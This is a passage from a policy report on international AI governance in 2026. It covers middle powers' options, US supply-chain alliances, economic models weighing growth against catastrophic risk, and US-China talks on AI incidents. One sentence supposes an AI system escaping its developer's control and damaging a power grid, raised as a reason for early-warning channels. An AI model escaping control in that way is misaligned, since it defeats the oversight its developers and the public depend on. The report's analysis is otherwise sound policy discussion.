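Threats to cut off these supplies would therefore be dangerous. Brookings expects that even a cooperative effort by middle powers to build their own capacity could bring American pressure. The United States could attach licence conditions to advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage participation. It could also restrict chip imports under Section 232, a trade law covering threats to national security. Brookings concludes that middle powers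 should not use their place in the supply chain to coerce others, since both sides have reason for restraint.

Ariga suggests a less confrontational approach, in which middle powers inside Pax Silica could make access to shared projects and computing power depend on common standards for testing, documentation and incident reports. South Korea and the Netherlands are well placed to propose this because they matter to the chip supply chain and have led international talks on military AI. Ariga has military systems in mind, but civilian models could meet the same requirements. The proposal's weak point is that the United States would have to agree, or at least not object.

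#### Data

Japanese factories produce detailed operating data that developers need to train industrial robots. Federated training lets companies contribute to a shared model without giving up this data, because each site trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model. The data is therefore useful for a joint project, but less useful for enforcing a rule on frontier models, because developers can train a general chatbot without it. In addition, the February cable told American diplomats to oppose the kind of law that keeps data at home.

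#### Testing institutes

A good testing institute can influence developers without threatening them. Britain's institute received access to an earlier Mythos model and in April 2026 published an evaluation of how the model performed in simulated cyberattacks. Developers gain from such work because customers may trust an outside test more than a company's own. Chatham House says middle powers and the large AI companies share an interest in trust and stability, and advises governments to negotiate on these points as a bloc.

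Testing carries little risk of retaliation, but institutes usually need a developer's invitation to access its models. If several large public buyers accepted only models that a recognised institute had tested, developers would have a commercial reason to invite one. Combining testing and purchasing in this way seems the most practical basis for a common rule, although no group of middle powers has yet tried it on frontier models.

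### Alternatives to common rules

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for countries that want more control, none of which requires common safety rules. These countries can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a great power, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using technology from several places.

#### National capacity

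Japan is investing in Noetra, a project to build models for robots and other machines. It has 44 investors and expects to produce a major robotics model around fiscal year 2030. But its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Japan would own the models but still depend on American permission for the hardware.

Europe's plans have a similar weakness and may also be too small. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. It hopes to combine up to 10 billion euros of public money with at least 20 billion from private investors. The total is about 5% of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may invest in 2026 alone. The first centres are unlikely to start operating before mid-2028.

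*The Race Worth Winning* advises middle powers to concentrate on using AI well. They would secure access to foreign models through contracts and technical arrangements, then adapt their governments and industries to benefit from them. This is cheaper than building a frontier model. After June 2026, however, a contract with an American developer looks less secure, because the developer must obey an export order regardless of what it has promised its customers.

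#### Pooled projects

Several countries could train a model together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Training is a large fixed cost, while the cost of use grows with the number of users. If a model cost $3 billion to train, ten countries could each pay $300 million and run separate copies under their own laws.

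The same article notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the talent available, since it includes people born in these countries who now work for American companies. The figure for one training run also leaves out much of the cost. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort in industrial AI, including energy, chips and deployment, would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

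European experience shows that organisation matters as much as money. Airbus succeeded with a company responsible for delivery and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a project for shared European data and cloud services, had diffuse leadership and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

A successful pooled project could protect its members from a sudden loss of access, but a cyberattack or pathogen made with someone else's model could still harm them. The project would also be a new frontier developer, so other countries would have reason to ask what rules it followed.

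#### Alignment with a great power

Aligning with the United States or China is quicker, as a government can offer their companies energy, data or favourable treatment in return for technology and investment. The UAE's arrangement with OpenAI, for example, includes nationwide access to its chatbot. Nine days before the June directive, Chatham House recognised these benefits but warned that an ally may still lack access to the most advanced models in a crisis.

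### Pax Silica and conflicting memberships

Since Washington started Pax Silica in December 2025, it has become the main way for states to align with the United States on AI. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* recognise a reliable supply chain as "indispensable" to their mutual economic security. Members can gain investment, and some protection if China restricts exports.

At the June 2026 Pax Silica summit, the United States launched a separate declaration on AI opportunity that favoured pro-growth policies over restrictions, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Thirty-five governments signed the declaration, more than had joined Pax Silica.

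In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to those 35 governments. Its account, carried in TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world’s AI alliances* (2026), described a plan to exclude countries that also joined the World AI Cooperation Organisation, the rival framework China had launched in July. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read, according to The Jerusalem Post. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups.

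The draft letter did not mention China. It ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", which could also cover a group of middle powers with its own AI rules. Brookings considers that possibility the more important question for Tokyo, Seoul, Berlin and Brussels. But the letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the United States would send it or whether officials would change it first, so it is evidence of what some officials wanted rather than of settled policy.

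On 9 November, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration, a voluntary safety declaration whose signatories include American companies. Six days later, both signed a new Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. This suggests that Washington tolerates at least some overlap between the two groups of signatories, though it might be less tolerant of a binding rule that raised costs for the American companies.

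The San Francisco agreement is weaker than a mutual defence pact for supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten countries agreed to treat protecting these supplies as a shared task. The signatories were India, the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They proposed five working groups, on subjects ranging from innovation policy to technology security.

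The AI supply chain security declaration covers software, materials and know-how, as well as ports, energy systems and digital platforms. It creates neither a common list of controlled technologies nor binding export restrictions, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The site also cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to sign within days. Some EU members feared that Washington's proposed rules were too broad and would limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

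Middle powers that join Pax Silica for the money also cannot yet be sure how much they will receive. In March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department had also described a commitment of up to $50 million for the cargo project in Panama, but the public listing showed estimated total funding of $0, which may be a clerical discrepancy.

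### Growth, rivalry and the pull of Washington

Middle powers want safety, but like great powers they also want growth. The signatories of the Paris Declaration described AI as a source of unprecedented economic and social progress, and the EU has delayed parts of its AI law. Many governments hope that shared rules will make AI easier to adopt, since companies and the public may trust systems that have passed a known test. These governments are likely to lose interest if the rules keep useful products out of their markets.

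Middle powers also compete with one another. EU countries argue over where to put computing centres, which national company should lead and who should pay. Major changes to the EU budget need unanimous consent, so a single government can block them. France initially opposed EU membership of Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea disagree over technology transfer, and both want their own companies to sell the robots and chips that a joint project would need.

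Middle powers' record of cooperation outside AI is discouraging. At Davos on 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the American-backed system of international rules had collapsed and called on middle powers to unite. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting their NATO allies. Canada issued its own statement instead of organising a joint response, and Britain, France and Germany issued a separate one. Oxford Political Review concludes that middle powers cooperate more easily on specific economic interests than on general principles.

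At a 2026 summit in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration on the responsible use of military AI. More than 60 had endorsed the declaration at each of the previous two summits. Ariga attributes the reluctance partly to fear of accepting limits that rivals would ignore, and partly to uncertainty about relations with the United States or China.

The two declarations of November 2026 show the same tendency. Of the six countries discussed at the start of this section, five signed the American supply-chain declaration: India, Japan, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Only Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the safety declaration. The comparison is imperfect because the hosts may not have invited the same governments, but it suggests that these countries find it easier to accept a place in the American supply chain than to join a safety declaration.

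A smaller coalition remains possible. Countries that disagree about Iran or human rights can still exchange test results and warn one another about cyberattacks. Chatham House proposes building on the existing network of testing bodies, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Japan, and giving it a role in responding to crises. It suggests holding confidential talks between governments in Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom.

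Britain has the strongest technical claim to organise such a group, and will chair the G20 in 2027. Its close relationship with Washington could help it bring American companies to the table, but it may also make other governments doubt that Britain would defend a rule the United States opposed. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI.

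## The argument for putting growth first

Governments that put growth first usually accept that AI carries some risk. They oppose common rules because they expect AI to bring large gains in income and power, and they think rules would slow its development. They also argue that falling behind a rival would be worse than the risks of moving fast, and that a common framework would bind only the states that honestly follow it.

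Fear of falling behind a rival is a reason to reject rules that one country adopts alone, but it is a reason to reject a shared rule only if the rival would stay out or cheat. If a shared rule slowed both countries equally, neither would fall behind. Both would still lose some growth, so the size of that loss matters too.

### The American case in New Delhi and Shenzhen

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he predicted "unprecedented prosperity" for countries that embrace AI. He argued that policies focused on speculative risks hold back competition, protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. As a warning, he cited nuclear power, which he thinks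 the world abandoned for decades out of fear.

Kratsios only hinted at the rest of the argument. He described American policy as a strategy for winning the AI race, and dismissed international efforts that are symbolic or that take away states' self-determination. He didn't claim that other countries would break a common rule. William Hague's doubt about enforcing a binding treaty supports that claim better than anything in the speech.

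Two of his other objections have little to do with growth, and a government could hold both even if rules had no economic cost. He said that AI governance must be local because people's needs differ, and that central control in the name of safety could make tyranny more likely.

The United States also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live abroad. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the delegation announced new financing for countries that buy American AI and a corps of volunteers to help install it. It also announced an initiative on standards that would let AI agents from different makers work together securely. So the administration wants some shared technical standards, provided industry leads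 the work.

President Trump spoke more briefly at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Reports of his next sentence differ. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Business Standard, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says he opposed any form of "robust regulation". *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), based on White House pool reports, has the same words. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) and *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) have "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, whereas "globalist" would limit his objection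 to international ones, which is closer to what Kratsios said in New Delhi.

The administration does regulate AI when it wants to slow a rival. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop China from using American-designed processors in data centres there. In June it had made Anthropic withdraw two models. American policy therefore aims both to promote growth and to stay ahead of rivals, and these aims can conflict.

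At the same summit, China's leader, Xi Jinping, also called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider adoption, IANS reported. Unlike Trump, he combined this with a call for cooperation and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

### Gains so far

AI can raise a country's income in two ways. Companies' spending on data centres creates demand for workers and materials, and people who use AI may later produce more per hour of work. Only the higher productivity can make a country richer in the long run, but most of the measured gain so far has come from the spending.

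American companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate the effect on GDP. He compared the actual economy with a simulated one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American GDP, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

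The rise in technology shares also made households richer, and they spent some of the money. When Furman included this spending, the total gain was 0.6% of GDP, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, the economy would lose roughly the same amount.

A year earlier, Furman had calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, according to *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025). This does not prove the much larger claim, popular at the time, that AI was responsible for almost all American growth. The calculation subtracts the investment without subtracting the imports that went into it, and it leaves out what companies and the Federal Reserve would have done otherwise.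 Lower interest rates, for example, would probably have led to more building elsewhere. The 2026 simulation allows for these effects, so it is the better guide, although Furman stresses that it is only one model.

The simulation excludes productivity. Furman sees a small gain there but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Several studies by Federal Reserve economists are similarly cautious:

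- Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.
- Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI. Even so, AI adoption explains little of the national increase, most of which comes from a small set of industries.
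- Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI use is widespread but shallow. Executives reported gains larger than those the researchers could measure.

Opinions differ on whether a small effect on productivity is already visible. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had expected gains to appear soon in the national statistics, and concluded in March 2026 that a large upward revision was starting to show them.

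### Forecasts and the cost of delay

The case for large gains therefore depends on forecasts. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, because AI is spreading and improving quickly and is already speeding up research. Other economists doubt that current models can do enough of the economy's work to produce such effects. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports both this doubt and the opposing view of Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who expects massive productivity gains.

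Investors are acting as if the optimists are right. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, this would be larger than the canal, railway or electrification booms. But the figure is an estimate of the data centres' cost, and investors can overpay. The five largest buyers are expected to spend more in 2026 than their operations bring in, so they rely increasingly on loans and leases.

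The estimated cost of a delay also depends on these forecasts. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year without AI and 3% with it. If a rule delays AI by one year, income will afterwards be about 1% lower than it would have been. If AI raised growth to 10%, as some economists think possible, the same delay would lower income by about 7%. People who expect AI to raise growth a lot therefore have more reason to worry about slow rules, although more powerful AI could also do more damage.

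### What European rules have cost

Economists know more about the cost of older European laws than of AI rules. The most relevant of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has controlled how companies use personal data in the EU since May 2018.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. They assumed that the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel, so any new gap was the effect of the law. They estimated that the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. These figures cover only the first few months, when investors were most uncertain about enforcement. Some of the money may also have moved to American companies, which would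 have raised the American figures and made the gap larger than Europe's own loss.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The researchers then used a model of the market to estimate that, in the long run, both app use and the benefit to consumers would be about a third lower than without the law. The estimate does not include the value of better privacy.

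A French labour law allows a cleaner test. Companies face many extra duties once they have 50 employees, so a company with 49 has a reason not to grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just below the threshold were less likely to patent, and responded less when demand for their products rose. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5%. Nearly all of the loss was in small improvements rather than radical inventions. Companies that expected to grow far beyond 50 employees had less reason to stay below the threshold.

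These studies support the claim that rules can slow innovation, and Kratsios's complaint that rules protect established companies. A fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one. But none of the studies measures the effects of a safety rule for frontier models. An app may take one person a few weeks to build, so even a modest legal cost can make it not worth releasing, but a developer that spends billions of dollars on a model is unlikely to abandon it because of a few million dollars of testing. The French results suggest a more specific risk for AI. If duties begin at a compute threshold, some developers may train their models just below it.

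### The EU AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that these duties would add 6,000 to 7,000 euros to the cost of a typical high-risk system priced at 170,000 euros. Checking compliance could cost another 3,000 to 7,500 euros, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the price. Users would also have to pay for human oversight.

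The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, published a much higher estimate in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It expected the law to cost 31 billion euros over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that this calculation misused its figures. Its highest estimate of the extra cost, 17%, applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

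Both estimates are forecasts made before the law passed. They also predate ChatGPT and the duties lawmakers added for general-purpose models, so they are almost no help in estimating what the Act costs a frontier developer.

The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were not ready. The delay does not cover the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

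The postponement shows that even the EU gives weight to growth, and that a government can make a rule more expensive by managing it badly. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, which gave an advantage to those that waited. Kratsios named regulatory uncertainty as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and the EU has provided little certainty.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

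If AI could bring both rapid growth and a catastrophe, a government has to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept for more growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones presents a simple model of this choice, in which a society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* but also brings a probability *δ* that humanity dies out.

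To compare the two, Jones needs a value for human life in terms of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*. It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*.

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra consumption. Suppose the AI brings growth of 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using the AI.

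It should not continue forever, because as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from additional money. With these numbers, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value.

Economists describe this with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The value of life, *v*, then rises slowly: *v* = 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today and log is the natural logarithm. *v* reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times its present level. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity has about a 67% chance of surviving that long, so this society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

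When *γ* is 2, each doubling of income adds half as much wellbeing as the doubling before it. The formula becomes *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% above today's level. Society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%. When *γ* is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 2%.

The answer depends just as much on the size of the risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12% of consumption. This is more than the 10% gain, so society should never start, for any of these values of *γ*. Jones chose both risk figures only as illustrations, and nobody can yet measure the real risk.

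#### Longer lives and infinite income

In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking, and also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
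|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing money can buy. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they are worth more to a rich person and directly offset the risk of death. The best argument for developing AI quickly may therefore be medical research rather than economic growth.

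People would also disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the numbers. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5 when *γ* is 2. That person would accept the AI at a yearly risk of 2%, which the average American should refuse. A rich country that shares the danger but gets only 3% growth from the AI should refuse even a 1% risk, because its expected loss is still about 6%. This could help explain why a wealthy middle power might want more caution than the country where the developers are based.

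*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the falling value of extra income, but warns that a few people with an unusually high tolerance for risk may decide to deploy the most powerful AI. They could act as if *γ* were 1 or less, while most of those affected would choose a higher value.

Jones leaves out two important options: waiting until the AI is safer, and spending money to make it safer. His lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list a later paper on how much to spend. Even in the simple model, the amount worth spending could be large. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% is worth 3% of everyone's consumption.

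### Acemoglu and Lensman on waiting and learning

Most dangers from AI are less extreme than extinction, and societies can learn about them over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a promising technology that might later prove harmful.

Their economy has many sectors, such as schools, banks and factories. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A school system might find, for example, that pupils cannot do without chatbots even after teachers learn that the chatbots harm learning. The damage in each affected sector is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

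Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there is a hidden flaw. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. It is therefore best to start in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and move to the others later.

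In this example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, a disaster would cost a sector one to five times its output, and half the sectors that have switched could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Surprisingly, the faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because faster improvement makes a later disaster more damaging. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison.

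Private companies would adopt the technology too soon, because they would not pay for all the damage. A government could correct this by taxing use in each sector according to the harm that sector could cause other people. That requires more information than governments usually have. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and make the most dangerous ones wait.

The argument for very slow adoption depends on some strong assumptions. One is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. But many problems with AI appear only when large numbers of people use it, so society would learn less by waiting than the model assumes. Another is that the damage would be large. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse, so their result is a better argument for restricting a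 few dangerous uses than for delaying AI in general.

### Falling behind a rival

Neither model includes a rival country that might go ahead anyway, which is the biggest gap between them and the American argument. If a rival releases a dangerous AI model, a careful country bears some of the harm and misses the gains. Its caution therefore protects it less than Jones or Acemoglu and Lensman would suggest.

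How bad it would be to fall behind in AI depends on whether the concern is income or power. A country can become richer with AI that someone else invented, because its companies can buy access to foreign models or download open-weight ones. Kratsios told his audience in New Delhi to adopt the best technology available now instead of trying to build everything at home. If that is good advice for India, being second in AI cannot be an economic disaster. A country in second place would lose some profits and depend more on its suppliers, but it would still get most of the growth.

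Power is relative, so a country could be worse off if a rival gained a large lead in cyberattacks or weapons, even if its own economy were booming. A delay of a few months might therefore matter, especially since the best Chinese models were only slightly behind the best American ones in early 2026. But the United States has several times as much compute as China, which gives it some time for testing. Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to be decisive.

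Speed can also weaken a country against its rivals. Foreign attackers can use a model that a developer releases with poor safeguards, and a rival can catch up at once by stealing weights that the developer didn't protect. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June suggests that it agrees.

Like Hague's objection, the claim that common rules would miss dishonest states applies more to secret government programmes than to products on public sale. States could also write a rule that takes effect only when both great powers have joined, which would remove the fear of being bound alone. Whether inspectors could detect cheating is partly a technical question about chips and data centres, so those who put growth first cannot settle it by assuming that inspectors would fail.

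### Trust, accidents and narrow rules

Supporters of common rules can defend them without ranking safety above growth. They can argue, for example, that people use a technology more when they trust it. Kratsios partly agrees. He called adoption the critical bottleneck for AI and said policies to protect the public are necessary to earn its trust. He wants those policies to be national and specific to each use, such as rules that protect children. But a business that buys a foreign model has similar reasons to want proof that someone competent has tested it.

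There is less evidence that rules increase adoption. Baslandze and colleagues found that American companies are using AI in a shallow way, but this could be due to cost, lack of skill or weak results as much as lack of trust. The GDPR gave people more control over their data, yet Janssen and colleagues estimate that app use still fell, so it isn't safe to assume that protection makes up for its economic costs.

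A serious accident could slow AI much more than a testing rule would, as Kratsios's own example of nuclear power shows. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan took its reactors out of service, and by May 2012 none was running. Germany decided to close all its reactors and shut the last three in 2023. Fear of accidents was only part of the problem, because high building costs had already hurt the industry in many countries. Still, better flood protection at Fukushima would have cost far less than the shutdown.

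AI has had a smaller case of this kind. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. But its rival Waymo kept operating and expanded. An accident is most likely to stop a whole industry if the public thinks every company has the same problem.

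Much also depends on how broad the rules are. The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act cover many companies that use AI for ordinary work. A rule limited to frontier models would apply to a handful of developers, and not to schools, shops or most start-ups. Countries could agree on such a rule without settling how each of them should deal with bias or copyright.

Suppose the 30-day testing period in Trump's order of June 2026 became compulsory and delayed every new model by 30 days. If AI added one percentage point to yearly growth, income would always be about 0.08% lower than without the test. With Jones's value of life, the test would be worth this cost if it reduced the total chance of extinction by at least about 1 in 7,000. If AI added eight points to growth, income would be about 0.7% lower, and the test would have to reduce the chance by at least about 1 in 900.

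These figures leave out the cost of the tests and the possibility that a rival would use the 30 days to overtake, and they hold only if the tests work. But they show that a supporter of rapid growth can favour a narrow rule without believing that catastrophe is likely. A long approval process for every use of AI would be much harder to justify this way.

### Public opinion

In surveys, most people want AI to be regulated, including in countries whose governments put growth first. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary.

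The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) shows that attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. Across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, while 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A median of 53% trusted the EU, which had regulated AI the most, to regulate it effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries with the most power over AI.

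In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with competition against China, asked adults in the United States to choose directly between speed and safety, which neither of the other surveys did. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

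Such answers are easy to give because they have no consequences for the respondent. People might choose differently if slower AI meant a delayed cancer treatment or a lost job, and few respondents had a particular treaty in mind. The polls also date from 2025, before the cyberattacks of autumn 2026. Even so, they give little support to the idea that voters are pushing their governments to put speed first.

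## Why the United States and China accept some shared rules

The United States and China both want faster AI development, and each treats the other as its main competitor. Even so, they agreed in 2026 to hold regular talks on AI risks and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their presidents also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. The two governments have not put any of these agreements into a treaty.

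### Shared interests without trust

Two governments share an interest in preventing anything that would leave both worse off. They can share this interest without having the same values or trusting each other to keep promises that no one checks. The United States and China disagree about censorship, surveillance and Taiwan, but neither would gain from a war that began with a software error.

An AI system that analyses radar data could mistake a missile test for an attack. If software could order the response, the other country would face a real attack and might retaliate. An officer who has to approve the response may notice the mistake. Each country has a selfish reason to keep this check on its own forces, because it would suffer the retaliation. But it may also fear that a rival with faster, automated weapons would win while its own officers were still deciding. A mutual understanding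 eases that fear only if each side believes the other is following it, which requires some trust or verification.

Both governments also want to keep dangerous tools from criminals and terrorists. An engineered pathogen could kill people in either country, whoever released it. The two governments' interests overlap less on state-aligned hackers, who seem to have carried out some of the attacks of autumn 2026.

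The third shared interest is early warning of serious incidents. If an AI system in one country damaged a power grid or escaped its developer's control, the other country might have only hours to protect its own networks. It would also want to know that the event was an accident and not an attack. But a warning reveals a weakness that a rival could exploit before anyone repaired it, so a government may be slowest to report the most serious incidents.

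### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Most of what the public knows about the talks comes from separate statements by the two governments, which often differ.

#### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva under President Biden. Afterwards both governments said they had exchanged views on AI risks, but they issued no joint text. In its own statement, the United States raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance.

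MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the poor result partly on the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into trade and politics.

The meeting did not lead to a regular dialogue, but six months later Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

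#### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about the hacking ability of its Mythos model restarted the talks. Before President Trump travelled to Beijing in May, US officials said they would explore a new channel for regular discussion of AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

Both governments confirmed that the leaders had agreed to further talks. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander quote no similar Chinese statement about a protocol.

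Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said the "standard" ones. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) went further than Trump, reporting that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, pointed out that nobody had signed anything.

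#### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. The meeting was the countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, though *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mistakenly called it their first overall.

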